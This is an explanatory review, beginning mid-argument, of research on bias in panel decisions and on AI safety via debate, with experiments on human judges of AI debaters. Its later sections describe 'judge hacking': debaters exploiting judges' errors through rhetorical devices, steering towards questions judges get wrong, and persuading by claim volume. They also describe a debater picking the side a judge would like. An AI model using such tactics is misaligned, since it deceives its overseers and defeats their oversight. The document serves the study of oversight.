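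Anonymity is also hard to achieve. In 22% of reviews of redacted applications, the reviewer correctly named the applicant or the research group. Scientists in a small field recognise one another's methods and early results, and applicants often cite their own work. Redacting and checking each application took between 4 and 12 hours. According to *Blinding peer review* (Taffe, 2021), NIH receives about 55,000 research applications a year. At that rate, redacting and checking them all would occupy between 110 and 330 people full time. Asking applicants to leave out their own names would take far less work.

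The committees that allocate time on the Hubble Space Telescope did adopt anonymous proposals. The Japan Times reports that women then had a higher success rate than men for the first time in 18 years of records, and that lesser-known institutions got more time. This before-and-after comparison shows a change in who won, and the NIH trial showed a change in ratings, but neither shows whether the winning projects produced better science. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* cites studies of journals in which hiding authors' names reduced some biases but did not improve the quality of the reviews.

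### What concealment can lose

Hiding a team's name also hides its record. Suppose two proposals look equally good on paper, but one team completed eight of its last ten projects and the other completed four. If those records are a fair guide, a panel that knows them can pick the first team and have an 80% chance of getting a completed project, compared with 60% for a panel that has to pick at random. But if members knew only that the first team worked at a more famous university, and fame did not predict completion, hiding the name would not make their choice any worse. It therefore makes sense to hide cues that don't help predict outcomes beyond what the other evidence shows, or that members badly overrate.

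A funder can hide applicants' names while reviewers score the science, then reveal them so reviewers can judge whether the team could do the work. NIH has made a more limited change. For applications due since late January 2025, its reviewers judge only whether the investigators and their institution have adequate expertise and resources, and no longer give them numerical scores. But reviewers still see the names from the start and can let them influence the overall score. Comparing scores from before and after the change could show whether famous institutions lost some of their advantage, though not whether NIH now funds better research.

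Transcripts would remove most of what Hu and Ma measured in founders' pitches, because the score they used depended mainly on the voice. But some of a presenter's manner would remain. In Younan and Martire's research, a rude expert lost about as much credibility when jurors only read his testimony as when most of them watched him on video. To remove manner as well, an organisation would have to replace the presenter's words with a neutral summary, and whoever wrote the summary could slant it.

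A transcript also removes evidence of how well the founder sells, which matters if the business depends on selling. As with a team's record, investors could judge this separately, perhaps by scoring the product and market from the transcript, then watching the pitch and scoring only the founder's selling. Tsay's comparison of silent video, sound and text can't show whether this would help, because it didn't test who could pick the successful companies.

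### Interviews that make predictions worse

Meeting someone can make a judgment less accurate even when the judge already has good information. In an experiment reported in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades. They knew each student's past grades and course schedule, and interviewed some of the students but not others. Their predictions were less accurate for the students they had interviewed.

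Some interviewees secretly used a random rule to choose their answers, so the answers contained no information about them. The interviewers did not notice and still felt they had got to know the person. In a later study, participants said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview. Dana and colleagues think people fit whatever they hear into a coherent story, which then distracts them from more useful information.

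A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose past grades have a correlation of 0.6 with future grades, and the interviewer's impression is pure noise. If both are on the same scale and the interviewer gives the impression a share *w* of the weight, then

correlation of the prediction with future grades = 0.6(1 − *w*) / √[(1 − *w*)² + *w*²]

The correlation falls to 0.54 when the impression gets a third of the weight, and to 0.42 when it gets half. Any attention to a useless cue takes weight from a useful one, so this happens even if the interviewer isn't biased for or against anyone.

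The researchers tested accuracy directly by comparing predictions with actual grades. But past grades predict future grades unusually well, and a panel judging a new company or an untried line of research has nothing comparable. The interviewers were also students rather than professionals.

Structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks every candidate the same job-related questions and scores each answer against a written standard, predict job performance better than unstructured ones. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of hiring research and estimated that structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Both estimates could overstate how well interviews predict the work itself, because performance usually means a supervisor's rating, and supervisors may like the same charming people as interviewers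 do.

### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Dan Lovallo, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, adapted the structured interview for decisions such as whether to buy a company. They called their method the mediating assessments protocol. A mediating assessment is a judgment on one criterion, made before any judgment of the whole. *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from the book *Noise*, sets out the steps, which an investment committee could follow like this:

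1. Before considering a company, the committee chooses a few criteria that overlap as little as possible, such as the market, the technology, the managers, the finances and the price.
2. For each criterion, analysts compare the company with similar ones. "In the top fifth of the markets we have looked at" is more useful than "large".
3. Different analysts work on different criteria and don't tell one another their conclusions.
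4. At the meeting, the committee discusses one criterion at a time and postpones any talk of the decision.
5. On each criterion, members score alone, look at the range of scores, discuss it and score again.
6. When all the scores are final, members look at them together and make the overall decision. They can use their intuition and don't have to follow the average.

Kahneman said in an interview quoted by NZ Herald that an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition". He had learned the value of delaying it as a psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. By his account, the army's existing interviews barely predicted which recruits would become good soldiers. He had interviewers rate six traits one at a time, then close their eyes and give an overall impression. The new ratings predicted performance moderately well, and the final impression did about as well as the sum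 of the six ratings.

The argument for the protocol draws mainly on such research about interviews, which is indirect evidence for panels that judge drugs or companies. The protocol's protection against a persuasive advocate should depend on the third step. Suppose that a founder's charm adds two points to any score given by someone who has met him. If all the analysts have met him, the average of the five scores rises by two points. If only the analyst who assesses the managers has met him, the average rises by 0.4 points. Dividing the assessment into five scores doesn't reduce his influence by itself, and if the panel members have all met him, his charm can still sway them at the last step.

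NIH reviewers have long scored separate criteria, but they do so after reading the whole application, including the applicants' names. Nakamura and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Elena Erosheva and others, who found that these separate scores fully accounted for the racial gap in overall scores. Either the criteria picked up real differences between the applications, or reviewers' general impressions had already influenced their score on every criterion. Either way, scoring the criteria separately did not remove the gap.

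Scoring by criteria also favours cases that are good all round. On a ten-point scale, a company with one score of 10 and four of 4 averages 5.2, below a company with five scores of 6. Venture firms that use a champion rule want to catch companies like the first, so they would need to look at the highest score as well as the average. They can do this under the protocol because members see all the scores before deciding.

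### Warnings, training and checklists

Telling panel members about a bias and asking them to resist it may not be enough, though it would be much simpler than changing the procedure. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony write in *Before You Make That Big Decision…* that, in their experience, awareness of biases has done little to improve business decisions. Laboratory evidence supports this for at least one bias. In 1996 Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers still influenced people's estimates after a warning that this could happen.

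Judges can be swayed too. In a 2001 study, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some judges first had to rule on a claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court, which was plainly false given his injuries. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 from judges who had not seen the claim. In 2007 the same researchers proposed that judges take more time, write out their reasons and use checklists. They had tested judges' intuition but not the checklists. A checklist can remind a judge to consider something she might have forgotten, but she can't use it to measure how far a confident witness has already moved her estimate.

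Directions to jurors seem to work better when they explain the problem they warn about. In *Evaluating witness testimony* (Helm, 2021), 411 British adults read about a murder case with two eyewitnesses. In the strong version, both witnesses identified the defendant immediately and independently. In the weak version, one named him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from her. Some participants first read a brief warning that honest, convincing witnesses can be wrong. Others read a longer direction that described experiments on false memory and explained how such memories form.

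| Direction | Guilty, strong evidence | Guilty, weak evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 41% | 31 points |
| Longer explanation | 73% | 24% | 50 points |

The explanation reduced convictions when the evidence was weak but not when it was strong, as expected if it made jurors more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. The brief warning did not significantly change verdicts. However, the evidence that the explanation widened the gap between conviction rates on strong and weak evidence is only suggestive (p = 0.096), and the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to a gain of about 40 points. Helm could not check verdicts against the truth, but all eight memory experts who read the weak version would have acquitted, so the explanation brought jurors closer to expert opinion.

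Participants read the direction before the evidence, but English judges usually give directions afterwards. Helm argues that this matters because jurors build a story as they listen, and a later direction has to compete with that story. Participants also read a short summary on their own, so neither deliberation nor a real witness's manner could affect their judgments.

Training can also improve accuracy. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies, researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training made forecasts 6–11% more accurate, by a standard score, in each of four years. The module taught volunteers what to avoid and also gave them methods to use, such as starting from how often similar events had happened before.

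A venture firm could show its partners recordings of old pitches, ask them to predict how each company did, and then tell them the results. This would be more specific than warning them about charming founders. The recordings would have to include companies the firm had turned down, to avoid the selection problem in Hu and Ma's data.

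## Does hearing two AI debaters protect a single human judge?

Training and clear directions can make judges more careful, but a careful judge may still lack the knowledge to spot a flaw in an advocate's argument. In an AI debate, an opponent with the same knowledge as the advocate has an incentive to point out the flaw. Human judges have usually been more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser that might be arguing for the wrong answer. It is less clear that they are more accurate with a debate than with no help, and a debater's style of argument can still sway them.

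### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for questions that people cannot judge directly. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Two AI systems receive a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements in support of their own answer or against the other one.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
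4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so over many debates the systems learn whatever wins.

After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate each time.

Suppose two AI systems debate where a human judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until neither can say anything that would change the judge's mind. Each reply addresses the weakest point of the previous one, so the judge never has to compare every beach and temperature.

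Debate depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent would expose anything else. They say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a given kind of question.

Some questions in mathematics fit the assumption well. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but the debater also has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the opponent says which. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In general, a judge who can check only simple steps could use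 perfect debates to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Experts believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of problems whose answers can be checked directly.

This result assumes that the opponent can find the error and that the judge gets the last step right. If the judge prefers a false statement there because it sounds better, the honest debater loses despite arguing perfectly. The experiments with human judges also use a looser version of the game, in which the judge weighs a whole exchange of arguments instead of checking one small claim.

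### From one adviser to two

The first experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to questions about a long text. The arguments did not help readers who hadn't read the whole text choose between the answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but readers still did about as well without any arguments.

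*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Consultancy represents the worst case of ordinary chatbot training, in which people reward the answers they find convincing. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

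Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When the AI model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find an advantage with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had the debating model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive.

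| Experiment | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made an AI judge more accurate, because their skill helped the right side more than the wrong one, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The debate finding is the most encouraging of the early results, since training a system to win debates will make it more persuasive.

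### Why hidden texts made debate look stronger

In both of these experiments, the debaters had read the story and the judge had not. The judge therefore learned something from every genuine quotation, and each debater had a reason to reveal passages that the other would leave out. Debate both gave the judge evidence and tested the arguments. A judge who already has the evidence benefits only from having the arguments tested.

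In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Goodman and Shah (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge's unaided answers when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem.

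Hiding the text from the judge is a fairly reasonable way to simulate debates between future AI systems, because a very capable system will know things that its judge doesn't. But it may also reason in ways that the judge can't follow, and quotations can't make up for that. Khan and colleagues admit that their results depend on verified quotations, without which the debater on the wrong side could have invented a different story. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

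Even with hidden texts, it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from refuting lies. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also tested giving the judge a separate case for each answer, with neither side replying to the other.

| What the judge heard | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 73.5% right | 56.7% right |
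| A separate case for each answer | 82.2% right | 62.0% right |
| A debate | 82.5% right | 65.7% right |

Just hearing both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single adviser on the easy questions and about 60% of it on the hard ones. Rebuttal added at most a few points, even though debate's central assumption is about rebuttal.

### Judges who start with an opinion

People often have firm opinions on the subjects they ask an AI about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The judges gave a first answer, spent three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, and then answered again.

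| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. After the sessions, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference far too large to be chance. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance. The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so the experiment can't show whether debate would help people whose opinions had made them much less accurate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five later experiments with 507 human judges in all. Debate raised judges' accuracy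 from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not help.

Rahman and colleagues' figures also show how much a judge with a single adviser depends on that adviser being right. Judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. About half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up after talking to a wrong consultant. If the consultant is right in a fraction *p* of cases, and judges follow it as readily as they did here, then

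accuracy after consultancy = 37.4% + 46.5% × *p*

This equals debate's 70.1% when *p* is about 0.7. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, judges would be about 79% accurate. So debate is worth using when nobody knows how far to trust the adviser, the situation its inventors had in mind, but it may be a poor choice for questions that AI systems nearly always get right.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so judges' confidence ratings after consultancy were worse than no information, at least if judges meant them as probabilities.

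Debate may have helped here too because the evidence was hidden from the judges. The AI systems could cite scientific sources for each claim, while the judges learned of those sources through the arguments. The human experiment compared only debate and consultancy, so it can't show whether judges would have done just as well by reading the sources themselves.

### Four rhetorical devices

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) compared debates about the same case with and without a particular rhetorical trick, which the experiments above did not do with human judges. The cases were four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the story had suspected. Each side described the case, made its argument and gave a rebuttal.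 The judges read the debate but not the story.

The researchers wrote one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include one of four devices, leaving the other side's words unchanged. They wrote two such versions for each device and each side (the culprit's accuser and the innocent person's accuser), which made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates in total. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus for identifying the culprit.

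The first speaker's suspect got 66.9% of the votes when the first speaker used a device and 49.7% when the second speaker did. The signed shift is half of this difference, or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues also estimated it for each device:

| Device | What the debater did | Signed shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built the later argument around facts from its opening | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
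| Fallacies | Relied on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal, technical or professional-sounding terms | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Used more words and added a supporting reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four effects was significant alone. With only about 75 judges per device, the experiment had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a true shift of 8.6 points, so the results are little evidence about whether any particular device works. The estimates were similar, so they give no reason to think one device is more dangerous than another. The verbosity result is hard to attribute to style because the longer version contained an extra reason.

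The devices did not change the judges' overall accuracy, which was about 51% in both the plain and the rewritten debates. This is as expected, because the right and wrong sides used the devices equally often. Researchers use the term "judge hacking" for winning a debate by exploiting a judge's predictable errors. Training that rewards winning could teach both sides the same tricks, and their effects might then largely cancel out. The judge is in more danger of being misled if the wrong side relies on tricks more because it has fewer good arguments.

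Judges in the plain debates were right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though nobody used a device. The task was hard because the innocent suspects had already fooled many readers, and the experiment had no comparison group that judged without a debate. But the gap between this result and the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment fits their warning about verified quotations, which these judges did not have.

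Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge every rewritten debate, and kept a rewrite only if at least one model switched towards the side with the device and none switched away. Arbitrary jargon or padding would therefore probably have a smaller effect than the 8.6 points. But training a debater to win would select for effective tricks much more persistently than one round of screening, so the estimate is not necessarily too high for a trained system.

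A more serious limitation is that the opponent never answered the rewritten argument. The opponent's words were taken from the plain debate, so it couldn't point out a false choice or tell the judge that a technical term meant nothing. The experiment shows that people respond to these devices when nobody exposes them, but it doesn't test whether an alert opponent could undo the effect, as debate's central assumption requires.

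The plain debates also make the average harder to interpret. In them, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker's suspect. Giving the first speaker a device did not raise this figure, but giving the second speaker one cut it to 49.7%. Perhaps the first speaker was already so far ahead that a device could add little. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the 70.8% could be several points off, and it would be rash to conclude that the devices help only the second speaker.

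### Does the first speaker have an advantage?

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the correct side, which accused the real culprit, always spoke first in two of the mystery stories and always spoke second in the other two. The comparison is therefore also between two pairs of stories, which may differ in difficulty.

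Accuracy varied widely between stories. Among judges who explained their decisions, it was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Even if speaking order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the correct side went first in both of the easiest stories. When Stelmakh and colleagues randomly chose who opened discussions of conference papers, they found no advantage in going first. Running every story in both orders would show whether speaking order matters in AI debates.

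The plain debates suggest that humans and AI models respond differently to the same arguments. Human judges chose the first speaker's suspect 71% of the time, but the six AI models did so in only 9 of their 24 verdicts. Everyone judged the same four debates, so differences between the stories can't explain this. Researchers who test debate with AI judges, as Kenton and colleagues did, may therefore miss weaknesses that only people have, or find some that people don't have.

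### Noticing the trick

Only 30% of the judges who read a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used the device. In the plain debates, which had no bias, 49% still reported noticing some, compared with 55% in the rewritten ones.

Judges who correctly identified the side with the device were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Recognising a device may protect people from it, but the researchers asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be readier to call an argument biased once they have rejected it. Noticing the device also didn't help judges find the culprit, as those who identified the side with it were right 52% of the time and the others 51%. Half of the devices were on the correct side, so a judge who marked down every argument containing one would be more sceptical of good and bad cases alike, without getting better at telling them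 apart.

Confidence and experience didn't protect judges either. Judges who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 94% of the time. Familiarity with the device in question also didn't help Liu and colleagues' judges.

Judges who said they relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges, but they had mostly read the easier stories. They did much better than other judges on one story and somewhat worse on another. They also voted for the side with the device 69% of the time, so focusing on the evidence did not stop them from being swayed by how a debater presented it.

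### Arguing for what a system believes

Most debate experiments assign one side the right answer and treat the other as the liar. But a system that wrongly believes its answer isn't lying, and may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. To study belief directly, Carro, Mester and colleagues (*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, 2025) asked four AI models 300 moral and other subjective questions several times and in different words, and counted a consistent answer as a belief. That left 145 questions on which all four models were consistent.

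The models then debated these questions in front of a weaker AI judge. All four won more often when they argued for what they believed. This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. But AI models learn from much of the same material, so the judge may have shared the debaters' beliefs and favoured arguments it already agreed with. When different models debated the same question many times, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part.

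However, when a different AI model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A human judge who rewarded well-made arguments might therefore reward insincere ones. Before some debates, the researchers also described a judge who would probably disagree with the debating model and let the model choose its side. It often chose the side that the judge would like.

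In these debates, the judge favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying. This order effect is the opposite of the one Liu and colleagues found. The experiment can't show whether sincerity helps people reach the truth, because none of the questions had a correct answer and no humans judged the debates.

### AI and human persuaders compared

How much a judge needs protection depends on how persuasive the debaters are. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4, given personal information about the other person, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. But most of the humans researchers had compared with AI were ordinary members of the public, who may not argue very well.

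*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with stronger human persuaders. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The human persuaders included former world debating champions, who chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

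| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

None of the 275 people in the first three groups did better than the average AI system. Elite debaters narrowed the gap after about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, but did not close it. AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers when people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A judge gives a verdict straight after the debate, so this fading offers no protection.

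The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. Groups that made more factual claims per conversation were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

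These people heard only one side, like a judge in a consultancy. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims, but a refutation often takes longer than the claim it answers. If a debater can make a false claim in 15 words and the opponent needs 50 to refute it, then with 150 words each, the opponent can answer only three of ten claims, even though each may be easy to refute. Khan and colleagues limited their debaters to 150 words a turn, which restricts the number of claims but doesn't remove this imbalance.

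In the original proposal, a debater who abandons one line of argument for another loses, so a long list of unrelated claims would not help a debater win. The experiments did not enforce that rule, and their judges had to weigh all the arguments together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that contests of persuasion demand too much of the judge, and has AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to a simple point that a weaker judge can check. Courts do something similar when they ask opposing experts for a joint report before the hearing.

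Stronger debaters may make the judge's task harder even under good rules. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in every game the overseer succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

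## Which panel procedures should be used by humans judging AI debates?

When one person judges an AI debate, their blind spots can decide the result. Some procedures that human panels use to limit such errors also suit AI debates. The best-supported arrangement so far is to have several people judge the same debate separately, then combine their votes without discussion. Showing half the judges the arguments in reverse order is also worthwhile and takes almost no extra effort. But voting can't remove an error that most of the judges share, and training that rewards a debater for winning will push it towards exploiting such errors.

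### Separate votes and discussion

In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, 507 people judged opposing statements about ten technologies and discoveries. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. Participants first gave their general belief on the topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and answered again. A comparison group questioned a single AI consultant that argued for one assigned statement.

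| Procedure | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
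| Majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Among people who judged a debate alone, 21% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4% switched the other way. After consultancy, the figures were 20% and 23%, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than it did after debate.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably too high, because that group happened to start worse than guessing. People in the two discussion conditions also judged a debate alone before they talked to anyone, so 324 people across all three conditions answered the same question before and after a debate. The share who were right rose from 48% to 59%. A gain of about ten points is still useful, but many judges kept their original mistake. Of the people who judged alone and held the false general belief, 20% chose the right statement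 before the debate and 44% after it.

For the voting rows, Carro and colleagues sorted individual answers from those same three conditions into 72 groups of three, matching judges who had read the same debate, and counted the votes. The judges never voted as groups themselves. In the weighted version, each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 90 outvoted two who chose the other statement with a confidence of 40 each.

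Accuracy improved by 19 points under both kinds of voting, compared with 13 points for the individuals in the groups. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a majority vote usually makes a group less accurate than its members when they are right less than half the time and more accurate when they are right more than half the time. Voting therefore enlarges any improvement that crosses 50%. Three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time would produce a correct majority 63% of the time, about what these groups achieved. So the debate accounts for most of the improvement, and voting adds perhaps four points to a single judge's accuracy.

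Confidence weighting did only slightly better than simple majority voting, producing the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups rather than 45. Confident judges were right more often. After a debate, 75% of judges with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same conditions. But the consultancy results show that a persuasive AI system can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Confidence weighting would then give the most influence to the jurors whom the debater had swayed most. An organisation should use confidence weighting only if confident jurors do better on test questions whose answers it already knows.

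When groups of two to four people discussed a debate afterward, their accuracy barely changed, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. They typed messages to one another for three to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. The experiment was too small to rule out a change in accuracy of five or six points in either direction. Still, grant panels showed a similar pattern, in which members came to agree with one another but not with other panels.

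Carro and colleagues did not assign people at random to vote or discuss, and the final accuracy of the two procedures was nearly the same. The main arguments for voting are that it takes less time and keeps the jurors' judgments independent. The debates were also fairly simple disputes of fact. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the judges.

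### Panels of AI judges

Human jurors are slow, so developers often use AI models as judges. They may be tempted to build a panel from several copies of one model. Carro and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters. They instructed each copy to hold either the true or the false general belief, then formed panels of two copies with one belief and one copy with the other.

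When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after deliberation. Accuracy fell most, from 93% to 82%, on panels where most judges held the true belief. The researchers counted deadlocked panels as wrong, and panels deadlocked 4.1% of the time, so deadlock could explain much of the five-point fall. But requiring consensus also pressured judges in the minority to conform. They changed their answers 54% of the time under that rule and 25% of the time without it. Judges in the majority rarely changed their answers in either case.

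Mixed panels of AI judges did better than uniform ones. In a panel of seven judges drawn from several AI models and given different demographic descriptions, deliberation raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. With seven copies of the same model, accuracy went from 51% to 48%, a fall that could be chance. In the mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong often moved to the right answer, while those who were right usually kept theirs. The reverse was true in the uniform panels.

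The experiment can't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using different descriptions. Some of the models in the mixed panels were also stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, and these panels were more accurate even before the debate. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change accuracy under any procedure.

Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) took the five best judges from a set of small language models and tested all ten possible juries of three. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, at three times the cost. The top judges made most of their mistakes on the same cases, so a majority vote rarely corrected them. Correlated errors limit the average score of a grant panel in the same way.

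### Judge hacking

Judge hacking, or winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors, is a particular danger when debaters break a large question into smaller ones and a person answers only the last. The person may answer ordinary questions reliably, but the debaters' choices determine which question the person gets. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that debaters may concentrate on unusual questions that people usually get wrong.

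Suppose a human judge answers 99% of small questions correctly, and a debater can steer an argument towards any of 100 final questions. If the judge's errors are scattered at random, there is a 63% chance that the judge would get at least one of those questions wrong. An honest opponent can try to steer the argument elsewhere, but a low error rate on ordinary questions does not guarantee safety.

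Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the institute, proposes having a jury of people oversee each debate. In the abstract of a talk, Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, calls this a partial remedy, because it works only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. The reasoning goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, whose theorem is the starting point for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If each of three independent jurors is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least two of them are right is

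*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three jurors judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. With seven jurors, it rises to 71%. But if a debater steers the jurors to a question on which each is right only 40% of the time, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

| Each juror is right | One juror | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
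|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 71% |
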